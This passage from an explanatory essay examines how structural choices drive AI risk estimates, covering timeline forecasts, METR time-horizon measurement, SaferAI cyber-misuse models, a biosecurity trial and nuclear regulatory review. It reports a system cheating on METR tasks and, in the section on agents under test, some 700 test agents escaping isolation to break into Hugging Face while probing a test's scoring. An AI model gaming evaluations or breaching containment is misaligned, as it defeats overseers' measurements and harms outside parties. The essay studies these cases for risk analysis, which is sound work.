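Froolow replied that there was only one published model with numbers, and that those who preferred another structure should publish theirs. Froolow also thought a model with more routes might lower this particular risk, for example by making deliberate misuse more likely to cause a catastrophe first. When Froolow merged some of the steps as a test, leaving four, very low risks became less common but the geometric mean hardly changed.

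Merging steps doesn't answer the critics, though, because a shorter chain still has only one route to catastrophe. A better test would add a second route. If that route were independent and had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total would rise from Carlsmith's 5.1% to 9.9%. Carlsmith wrote that he was examining one specific worry among many, so leaving out the others was a choice of scope, but it would be a mistake to read his figure as the total risk from AI.

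Froolow was right that critics need to put numbers on their alternatives before anyone can compare them. But until they do, the routes the essay leaves out are a reason to present its result as the risk from one kind of catastrophe. Froolow later reworded some of the essay's claims this way.

### Adding time to the chain

In a later essay, Froolow changed the model's structure but kept the survey's average probabilities fixed, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The original chain estimates the probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens. The new model is a race between an AI catastrophe, another catastrophe such as a pandemic, and a technical solution that makes AI safe. Each simulated run draws dates from the survey answers, and whichever outcome comes first prevents the others.

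This lowered the risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for a solution was 2060. If the central dates were 2055 and 2060, each with a 90% interval of 25 years either side, and the two dates were independent, the solution would come first about 41% of the time. A model that used only the medians would always put the catastrophe first.

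In the new model, moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

Part of the reduction came from probability moving to other catastrophes, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The model also treats the solution as a single event that removes the whole risk, which Froolow acknowledged was probably unrealistic. Because it draws the dates separately, it can pair one person's late date for catastrophe with another's early date for a solution.

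The new structure lowers the estimate from 9.8% to 6.7%. That change matters if the limit is 7%, but not if it is 3%, because both estimates exceed 3%. Froolow concluded that analysts had spent too much effort refining the probabilities and too little on the form of the model. The size of the change from one added feature supports that conclusion, even if 6.7% is no more reliable than 9.8%.

### A growth curve that fixes the date

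If the risk depends on when powerful AI arrives, forecasts of that date are also inputs to the risk model. One of the most closely examined forecasts comes from the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a story about rapid AI development that a team of forecasters published in April 2025.

The model extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under exponential growth, each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time. The model gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

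titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that this curve had little justification and largely fixed the date, whatever the starting horizon. An invented example shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time:

months needed for n doublings = 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The answer never exceeds 50 months, however large n becomes. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach a working month, about 167 hours.

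| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 47 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 13.3 | 66 months | 38 months |
| 1 second | 19.2 | 96 months | 43 months |

Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to one second, a factor of 900, delays the result by 49 months on the ordinary curve but only 12 months on the accelerating one. The forecast can therefore depend mostly on the assumed curve even when the starting value has little effect. An analyst who tested only the starting value would miss this dependence and might wrongly call the forecast robust.

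Titotal, a computational physicist, noted that the code was only about 300 lines long, so outsiders could test it. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another modeller recalled setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because such growth looked suspicious. A commenter on a draft of titotal's critique had made a separate forecast from the same kind of data, with a median of 2030 and less than a 10% chance of 2027, but admitted that it, too, allowed for too little uncertainty about the type of curve.

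Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team checked titotal's article for errors before publication and released an updated model in June 2025. titotal thought the update fixed some of the problems but left most of them. Lifland accepted that the model was imperfect but called it the "least bad" one available, and argued that publishing it showed readers where the team's dates came from and let others improve on it.

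Part of the disagreement was about what standard a model should meet before anyone uses it to make decisions. titotal wanted a strong conceptual basis or a good match with existing data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a review of the dispute, found that much of it concerned how closely a model's calculations must match past data, and argued that titotal sometimes asked for too much.

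Lifland's argument is a good reason to publish a model, but a weaker one to rely on its date, because even the best available model may not be good enough to distinguish 2027 from 2032. Matching the model to past data may not show which date is right either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements so far are compatible with more than one growth curve.

In the model the team released at the end of 2025, the full automation of coding comes about three years later than in its old model, mainly because the team assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. This difference gives some idea of how much such forecasts depend on model structure. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) took the time horizon to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

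### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It gives each system a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that h is not the length of time an AI can work by itself, and that many readers overstate its precision.

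METR has few long tasks with which to measure AI systems. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger set was nearly too easy for the best systems. *How to game the METR plot* had earlier objected that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where most of the progress in 2025 took place. Because the topics of those tasks were public, a developer could raise its score by training on similar work, even unintentionally.

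METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how much time horizon estimates depend on the analysts' choices. It focused on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because that model had the longest 50% horizon at the time, about 12 hours, so its estimate was the least constrained by data.

| Choice or source of doubt | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 either way |
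| Correcting an error that made the fitted curves too shallow | Up to 20% lower for recent systems |
| A different curve for success against task length | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

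The choice of curve can cause a better performance to produce a shorter estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve sloped gently to fit the failures on short tasks, which raised its estimate of success on long ones. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply. The horizon for an 80% chance of success almost doubled, to more than two hours.

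The result for public tasks came almost entirely from four machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 nearly always solved them, while its predecessor never succeeded in more than half its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar problems elsewhere. METR suspected that the 40% drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

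METR concluded that reasonable choices generally leave the horizon estimate inside its existing statistical interval. This is reassuring about each choice alone, but most of the alternatives lower the horizon, and several could apply together. For example, reducing a 12-hour horizon by 35% for the curve and 30% for task lengths would give about 5.5 hours, just below the 6-hour lower bound of a factor-of-two interval. This calculation is rough because the two corrections may overlap.

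### When cheating counts as success

The scoring rule had a much larger effect than any of these choices in June 2026, when METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the system cheated. Both higher estimates fell outside the 95% statistical interval around the lowest, which ran from 5 to 40 hours.

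An analyst can count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or exclude it. Suppose that, in 100 attempts, a system succeeds honestly 40 times, fails 30 times and cheats 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the analyst excludes the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. When there are few long tasks in the data, such differences can substantially change the fitted time horizon.

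More attempts would narrow the interval under each scoring rule but wouldn't show which rule to use, because that depends on the question. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone asking whether the system can do the task learns little from an attempt in which it cheated, because it might or might not have succeeded honestly. For a model like Carlsmith's, a tendency to cheat is also evidence about whether the system will pursue its objectives in unintended ways, so it would be better to report it separately than to include it in a measure of ability.

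### Which year the trend starts

A forecast needs a growth rate as well as a current value. In METR's figures from January 2026, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the full record since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 6.9 or 17 in a year.

All three can be correct descriptions of the past. The choice between them is a structural assumption about whether progress has permanently sped up. A late starting year reveals a real acceleration sooner, but leaves fewer systems to fit and makes it easier to mistake a short burst for a trend. The January figures predate the correction to METR's curves. If that correction cut the latest horizon by 20% and left the 2024 values unchanged, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days, far less than the difference in doubling time between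 the windows.

The following table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, if it grew at these rates from the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, starting at the end of June 2026.

| Horizon in June 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | June 2027 | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| 71 hours | October 2026 | December 2026 | February 2027 |
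| Over 270 hours | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |

Suppose a government will introduce new controls if it expects AI to reach that horizon by the end of 2027. With either of the higher estimates, the starting year doesn't matter, because all three rates meet the deadline. With the lowest, AI's horizon must double at least every 141 days to meet the deadline, so the trend since 2023 is fast enough but the trend since 2019 is not. The starting year therefore matters only if cheating counts against the system. At the bottom of the statistical interval, 5 hours, the horizon must double at least every 108 days, and even the trend since 2023 is too slow.

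The next measurement may not settle which row is right, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. To confirm that a system had reached 167 hours, METR would need many more tasks that take people weeks and would have to pay skilled people to complete them.

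## Models of AI-enabled attacks

A time horizon describes the tasks an AI system can complete. To estimate the harm someone could do with the system's help, modellers have to connect test scores to attacks, and so far they have few AI-enabled attacks to learn from. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published one of the first systematic attempts to make that connection in December 2025.

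### From a test score to a yearly loss

SaferAI's method starts from the product of frequency, completion and harm. For deliberate attacks, Murray and colleagues split the frequency into two factors, because AI might attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected result is 20 successful attacks and $10 million in losses a year. An attack usually has several steps, so the modeller estimates the probability of completing each one and multiplies these probabilities to get the attack's chance of success.

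The first estimates describe a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They come from crime statistics, case studies and reports by security companies. To check whether expert review would catch bad baseline numbers, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one person.

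The modellers then estimate how AI changes each factor. They take a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, and pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they use the IDEA protocol to ask experts what the factor would be if this were the hardest task an AI system could solve and attackers had full access to that system. The answers map benchmark performance to values for each factor, so an analyst can enter a new system's benchmark score and get a new estimate of the loss without consulting the experts again.

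A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run takes all its factors from one expert, whereas Froolow's simulation mixes optimists and pessimists.

### Nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It uses the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to find.

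With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine models, and the increase was largest in the amateur phishing model. The estimated loss was higher still in a second scenario, where AI could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues divided each increase among the four factors to find out what drove it. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the sum of the logarithms. If AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.1, the loss rises about fourfold, and the chance of success accounts for half of the rise. No factor dominated in all nine models, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. All four factors also contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the loss, so better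 data on any one of them would still leave much of that uncertainty.

The size of the increase depended heavily on who made the estimates. Nine human experts assessed one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, each a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with a different professional background. Both groups assessed the ransomware model, and their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%.

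Gaps of that size compound when quantities are multiplied. If three were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. In the ransomware model, the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The choice between humans and simulated experts would therefore matter greatly for almost any limit set near the results. The comparison suggests that the other eight models understate the increase, but it does not establish that the humans were right. One human gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

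Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and directions of change. Even these comparisons need care, because some of the changes in direction may come from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

### How a narrower range can lower the estimated loss

In two models, one of state espionage and one of ransomware attacks on large companies, 2025 AI systems appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also traced the reduction to the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This lowered the mean, just as a wider interval raised it in the laboratory example.

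Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a median estimate of $1 million and a 90% interval from $100,000 to $10 million. With a lognormal distribution, the mean is about $2.7 million. If the estimate with AI has the same median but a 90% interval from $333,000 to $3 million, the mean is about $1.25 million. The expected loss falls by more than half because the interval is narrower, even though the damage from a typical attack is assumed to be the same.

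To test whether the apparent benefit comes from the width of the ranges, an analyst can give both estimates the same proportional width, rerun the model, and see whether the benefit disappears. Until someone does this, the two results are weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

### Assumptions that hold in every run

As in Carlsmith's argument, the models make the probability of each step in an attack conditional on the step before it. They also make other structural assumptions, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it.

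| Assumption in the cyber models | Alternative | Effect of the alternative on the estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attackers has no direct link to the chance of success | Easier attacks attract more attackers | Higher |
| Alternative techniques fail independently | One defence blocks several techniques | Lower |
| Defenders do not respond to AI | Defenders adopt AI too | Lower |
| Attackers have full access to the AI system | Safeguards stop some of them | Lower |
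| Routes outside the model contribute nothing | Some attacks take other routes | Higher |
| People start every attack | AI agents start some | Higher |

The second assumption matters when an attacker can try more than one technique. If two techniques each work 30% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 51% of the time. If they always fail together, for example because the same software update blocks both, the figure is only 30%.

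Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. That may hold for a while, but even a modest response can reverse a conclusion. If AI makes attacks succeed 1.5 times as often, defenders can bring the loss back to the baseline by stopping a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The models also omit the AI systems' own safeguards because determined attackers had been able to get around them.

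The types of attacker, target and attack listed in SaferAI's method can be combined in 560 ways. The modellers chose nine of these combinations as scenarios, favouring those that were common in the past. Within each scenario, they set the contribution of any unlisted route to zero, which is the disguised omission discussed earlier. Adding up the losses from the nine scenarios would therefore leave out part of the total loss.

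Such a sum is a lower bound on cyber risk only if the nine estimates are not themselves too high, and the assumptions about defenders and safeguards could make them so. An analyst who wants a true lower bound also has to choose values for those inputs that err toward low risk.

### An attack by agents under test

An incident in July 2026 contradicted the assumption that people start every attack. Over three days, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked.

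People had started the test, but no criminal group or government had chosen Hugging Face as a target. SaferAI's equation does not adequately represent such an event. The number of human attackers is zero, so the expected loss from this route is zero regardless of the other factors. Multiplying the baseline by an increase due to AI does not fix this, because the baseline is also zero.

Murray and colleagues acknowledged that an AI agent might become a new kind of attacker. They thought their preference for familiar scenarios was justified for the following 12 months, because novel ones would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. The intrusion happened about seven months later. It makes the omitted pathway a credible alternative that a modeller should now test, but one incident is not enough to refute their judgement about the share of total losses.

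The new pathway would need its own initiating event, for instance:

expected yearly loss = test runs per year × chance that a run reaches an outside system × chance that this causes serious damage × damage

Suppose developers carry out 1,000 large test runs a year, one in 500 reaches an outside system, and 5% of the runs that do so each cause $100 million in damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, the same as from the 200 criminal groups in the earlier example. These figures are invented. The relevant evidence for estimating real ones would be records of tests and containment failures, which crime statistics do not include.

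The incident also bears on how to count attempts, because treating 700 agents as independent attackers could badly misstate the chance that at least one succeeds if they share information. SaferAI infers an attacker's intent from the type of attacker and attack. This works for ransomware gangs but would not have suggested an interest in a test's scoring system.

### When a benchmark reaches its ceiling

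The cyber models' "current" setting is now a year old. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench tasks it ran, given up to 30 attempts at each. SaferAI counts a task as solved only if the system succeeds more than nine times in ten, so this result doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 belongs in the models' highest setting. But Cybench clearly has little room left to distinguish leading systems.

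BountyBench scores started much lower, and an analyst would need a current score before running the models again. Using the October 2025 setting for today's systems would treat an outdated measurement as a fixed part of the model.

Saturation also creates a structural problem, because every system that solves all the tasks gets the same estimated risk, even if one is far more capable than the rest. Murray and colleagues therefore required benchmarks that were not yet saturated. Once a benchmark is saturated, widening the ranges for the experts' answers cannot restore the missing information, so the modellers have to choose harder tasks and ask the experts again.

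The two benchmarks also do not directly test the ability to deceive people, yet amateur phishing showed the largest estimated increase with the systems of 2025. That estimate depends on experts inferring skill at deception from skill at finding software flaws, so a direct test of persuasion would be better evidence.

### A network for phishing risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley paper, proposes a Bayesian network for deciding when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. SaferAI also stores its models as Bayesian networks, but built them mainly to calculate the loss. The Berkeley network would also let analysts reason backward from an observed attack to its likely causes.

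Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI can write convincing phishing messages. If it can, the chance of a high volume of attacks is 70%, and if it cannot, the chance is 20%. The overall chance of a high volume is:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5

If a study proves that AI can write convincing messages, the chance of a high volume of attacks rises from 50% to 70%. If analysts instead observe a high volume of attacks, the chance that AI can write convincing messages rises from 60% to 84% (0.6 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5).

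An analyst can vary the network's starting probabilities to see which affects the outcome most, but this cannot reveal a missing arrow between variables. Jackson and colleagues accept that the structure also needs regular review. They illustrate the approach with phishing and list evidence that could inform the variables, but the sample network does not produce a numerical result.

The choice of baseline affects which input AI appears to change. In one experiment, automated phishing messages got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as messages by human experts, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. With ordinary messages as the baseline, the click rate with AI was 4.5 times as high. With the experts' messages as the baseline, AI hardly changed the click rate, but it might let an attacker send many more messages, so its effect would be mainly on the number of attempts.

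Counts of attacks are harder to use because they don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. A model that attributed this entire fourfold rise to AI would overstate its effect.

The limit in the sample network is stated in words rather than numbers. It would be crossed if AI changed attackers' methods so much that defenders could not keep up, or caused a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". A threshold conclusion would require a measurable definition of such a shift and a maximum acceptable probability for it. Jackson and colleagues regard what counts as intolerable as a question for society that statistics cannot answer.

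### Bioterrorism and the trial with novices

As Murray and colleagues describe it, Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) starts from a hypothetical test result in which AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. It then estimates how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker.

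This makes the result easy to connect to an experiment, but the effect of a ten-percentage-point increase depends on the starting share. A rise from 1% to 11% multiplies the number of capable people by eleven, while a rise from 30% to 40% increases it by a third. If nothing else changed, the first rise would increase the frequency of successful attacks far more than the second.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues provided evidence on this kind of input from a randomised trial of 153 laboratory novices. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

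The trial had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. An approximate 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of seven. Righetti's ten-point rise lies just outside it, so the trial is evidence against a gain of that size from the systems it tested. The ratio between the two completion rates is much less certain. AI help could have cut the rate by nearly 80% or almost tripled it. In a model whose central result is half the limit, as in the laboratory example, doubling one factor is enough to reach the limit. The trial therefore does not rule out an effect large enough to reverse such a model's conclusion.

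It also concerns only one parameter, the chance that a novice completes certain laboratory work. It does not estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain materials, or how far a pathogen would spread. Undergraduates with scientific training might benefit more or less than novices.

Another limitation is that the trial used AI models from mid-2025. If METR's time horizon for software tasks has doubled every four months since then, it has grown about thirteenfold by October 2026. AI help with physical laboratory work may have improved much more slowly, since a person still has to carry out the steps, but an analyst cannot assume that it has not improved. For current systems, the trial's result is better used as a starting point with a wider range, extended mainly upward, than as a fixed value.

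### Laws that define harm without a probability

The three approaches would support different kinds of sensitivity test, but none comes with a numerical risk limit.

| Model | Held fixed | What varies | Limit tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber models of Murray and colleagues | Scenarios, attack steps, defenders and access to AI | Benchmark score and experts' estimates | None |
| Phishing network of Jackson and colleagues | Variables and the arrows between them | Probabilities, as evidence arrives | A verbal threshold |
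| Righetti's bioterrorism estimates | Lone attacker and a hypothetical gain in skill | Chance of an epidemic | None; the result is an increase in probability |

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk by the severity of a single incident, which must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but sets no maximum yearly probability. Jackson and colleagues note that it requires developers to specify measurable thresholds, which leaves the choice of threshold to the developer.

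The cyber models' results are also in the wrong units for this definition. They give the expected yearly loss from all attacks of one kind, so Kaplan and Garrick's objection to reducing risk to probability multiplied by consequence applies. A million $2,000 frauds a year would cost $2 billion, though none would be large enough to count, while a one-in-200 yearly chance of a $2 billion attack, which would count, adds only $10 million to the expected loss. The models also cannot test the criterion for deaths, because they measure harm in dollars.

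The spread of the results describes uncertainty about the average loss, so it doesn't give the chance of a billion-dollar incident either. Someone could be 90% confident that the average exceeds $1 billion a year and still think a single loss of that size very unlikely. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, partly because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average. A modeller applying the Californian definition would replace damage per success with the chance that a successful attack causes more than $1 billion in damage.

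Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, a category that includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. But signatories set their own criteria for accepting a risk, and the code gives no common probability limit. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare developers' results with limits set in advance, and leave policymakers to choose those limits.

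Companies' frameworks have the same gap. Jackson and colleagues report that xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that Magic, another AI developer, uses a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. xAI's criterion measures harm, while Magic's measures capability.

An earlier paper from the Berkeley group, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes closer because, for weapons of mass destruction, it proposes limits partly in terms of an attacker's probability of success, given an attempt. Such a limit could be tested directly against one input, but it would not fix the yearly risk, which also depends on how often attacks are attempted. At a 2% chance of success, one attempt every 20 years leads to a successful attack once in 1,000 years on average, while one attempt a year leads to one every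 50 years.

Until someone with authority sets a limit, an analyst can report break-even values for several possible limits. Suppose capable groups make 40 attempts a year on major infrastructure, one in 1,000 succeeds, and 10% of successes cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents would happen 0.004 times a year, or once in 250 years. If the limit were once in 100 years, the chance of success could increase by a factor of 2.5 before the rate of incidents reached it. A doubling would stay within the limit unless AI also increased the number of attempts by more than a quarter. If the limit were once in 1,000 years, the baseline rate would already exceed it before accounting for any effect of AI.

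## Who can supply or contest each input

An analyst alone can calculate how much an input would have to change to reverse a conclusion. But the analyst needs evidence to judge whether the true value could differ that much, and the people who have that evidence often work for the company under review. Nuclear licensing has an established procedure for getting such evidence from operators and letting others question it.

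### How the NRC reviews a reactor model

The procedure applies when a US reactor operator uses a risk model to support a request to change its licence. Drouin and colleagues expect the application to explain what the model covers and leaves out, how the result compares with the limit, and which assumptions could affect it. An operator that adds up risks from several hazards should also report each one separately, because a crude and pessimistic fire model can distort the total.

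If a key input could overturn the conclusion, the operator can narrow the request before applying. For example, an operator whose model omits fires can exclude any equipment that limits fire damage, so that the change cannot affect the fire risk. The operator can also refine the model or add a safeguard, such as a worker who patrols for fires. Drouin and colleagues point out that a patrol helps against slow-growing fires but is useless against a high-energy electrical arc, so the operator has to know which kind of fire contributes most to the risk.

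Peer reviewers then compare the model with an industry standard. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), trial guidance for newer reactor types, they check the assumptions, compare the model with the plant's design and, where possible, walk through the plant. They label each problem a "finding" if the operator must address it for the model to be technically adequate, or a "suggestion" if addressing it would merely be desirable. An operator may not rely on a newly developed method with an unresolved finding, but it can ask the NRC to judge the method directly.

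Finally, NRC staff review the application. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, the peer review lets them concentrate on key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns instead of checking the whole model. They can formally request more information, and they can reject the application if the operator has left out a relevant hazard without good reason or has failed to identify the key assumptions. Relying on the peer review saves the staff a lot of time, but it makes them less likely to notice a mistake that the operator and the peer reviewers share.

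### What a challenger has to bring

NRC staff can ask a question without proving anything first. To get a hearing, however, outsiders must show that the case may affect their interests, that the issue they raise is material to the licence, and that there is a genuine dispute about the law or the facts, as the U.S. Court of Appeals explained in *Beyond Nuclear v NRC* (2024). According to an NRC memo, they must also state the facts or expert opinions that support their claim. The commission introduced this rule to prevent abuse, after hearings had become longer and longer.

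A dispute about an input most clearly matters when a credible alternative could reverse the decision. The support a challenger needs to offer depends on the kind of input.

To contest a parameter, a challenger needs better data or a good reason to use a different value. New York State did this at Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City owned by Entergy. An owner seeking a 20-year licence extension usually has to compare the cost of possible safety upgrades with the value of the accident damage they would prevent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require the owner to make even the upgrades that pass this test, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*. New York disputed Entergy's figures for the cost of decontamination after an accident, since a higher cost would make more upgrades worthwhile. Entergy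 replied that its values had an established technical basis and that the state's did not suit the analysis. In 2016 the NRC's commissioners ordered further sensitivity analyses.

To contest a structural assumption, a challenger needs a credible alternative model. Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group, challenged the accident model for Entergy's Pilgrim plant on the Massachusetts coast. The group argued that the model seriously underestimated the consequences because it assumed that wind would carry radioactive material in a straight line. An expert witness thought it highly unlikely that the underestimate was large enough to make another upgrade worthwhile. This break-even argument can hold even if the straight-line assumption is wrong.

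Pilgrim Watch also objected that the hearing board had mistaken its case for an attack on the use of probabilities, when the group was arguing that probabilities derived from a flawed physical model are flawed too. That argument is correct, but someone still has to run the alternative model to see whether the flaw changes the decision. It would be reasonable to ask the challenger to show that the alternative is credible and could matter, then ask the operator, who already has the model and the data, to run it. The NRC renewed Pilgrim's licence in 2012.

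To contest a model's completeness, a challenger has to identify a cause of harm that the model omits and show that it could happen often enough to matter. In the laboratory example, an omitted cause would only have to add about 0.00033 pandemics a year to raise the mean to the limit. If a stolen virus has a 30% chance of starting a pandemic, one theft in 900 years would be enough. A challenger could not measure such a low frequency, but a documented theft from a similar laboratory would be a good reason to make the laboratories justify the omission, as NRC staff do with operators.

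### Sensitivity auditing

A challenger can follow all these rules and still have to accept the question that the model's sponsor chose. Saltelli and colleagues propose a broader review, called sensitivity auditing, which also covers who framed the question and who should take part in checking the answer. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, give a checklist of seven points, which amount to these questions:

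1. Is the model needlessly complicated, or is someone using it outside its proper range?
2. What does it assume, openly or tacitly?
3. Has anyone narrowed the uncertainty to make the result look firm, or exaggerated it to prevent regulation?
4. Did the modellers look for their weakest assumptions before critics could find them?
5. Can outsiders see how the model works?
6. Does it address the right problem, or only one party's view of the problem?
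7. Did the modellers test uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly?

Asking the first question exposed a weakness in global irrigation models, which contain many sub-models and dozens of factors. Lo Piano and colleagues report that a simple regression using only irrigated area gives nearly the same estimates of water use. Asking the second question would have helped with the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Saltelli and colleagues describe how banks priced them with a formula that relied on past correlations between defaults. The data came from a short period of rising house prices, so the formula made it seem very unlikely that many borrowers would default together.

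In the Dutch estimate of leukaemia from power lines, the assumptions experts considered most influential also tended to have the weakest support. The most troublesome were hidden in numbers the modellers had taken from other disciplines, so checking the modellers' own calculations would not have revealed them. Saltelli and colleagues therefore want an "extended peer community" that includes other disciplines and people with a stake in the issue. Lo Piano and colleagues would also include whistleblowers and investigative journalists.

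In the laboratory example, an auditor might ask who decided to count only laboratories in one country. That choice benefits the laboratories, while a neighbouring country would share the harm from an escape. Opponents of the work also have interests, and they could persuade the regulator to widen the interval for the chance of a pandemic, which could push the mean above the limit without new evidence.

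A number from someone with an interest in the outcome should be checked, but it may still be right. A laboratory that wants a permit may also keep the best record of its own escapes. Lo Piano and colleagues accept that each side can use the checklist against the other, and they see an advantage in making both sides engage with their opponents' evidence. When a conclusion depends on whether a result crosses a threshold, an auditor who finds a suspicious choice should replace it with a credible alternative and see whether the conclusion changes.

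### Who holds the evidence about AI

A reactor's operator holds most of the data about the plant. The evidence for a model of AI-enabled attacks is spread much more widely.

| Holder | Evidence | Input it can inform | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Test results and usage logs | What a system can do, and how people try to misuse it | Developers may report selectively |
| Governments | Threat intelligence | Number of attackers and their aims | Much of it is secret |
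| Outside evaluators | Independent tests and trials with volunteers | How much AI raises an attacker's chance of success | They need access to the system |
| Insurers | Claims for losses | Damage per successful attack | Claims omit uninsured losses and failed attempts |
| Domain experts and forecasters | Estimates | Inputs for which there are few data | Nobody may be able to check them |

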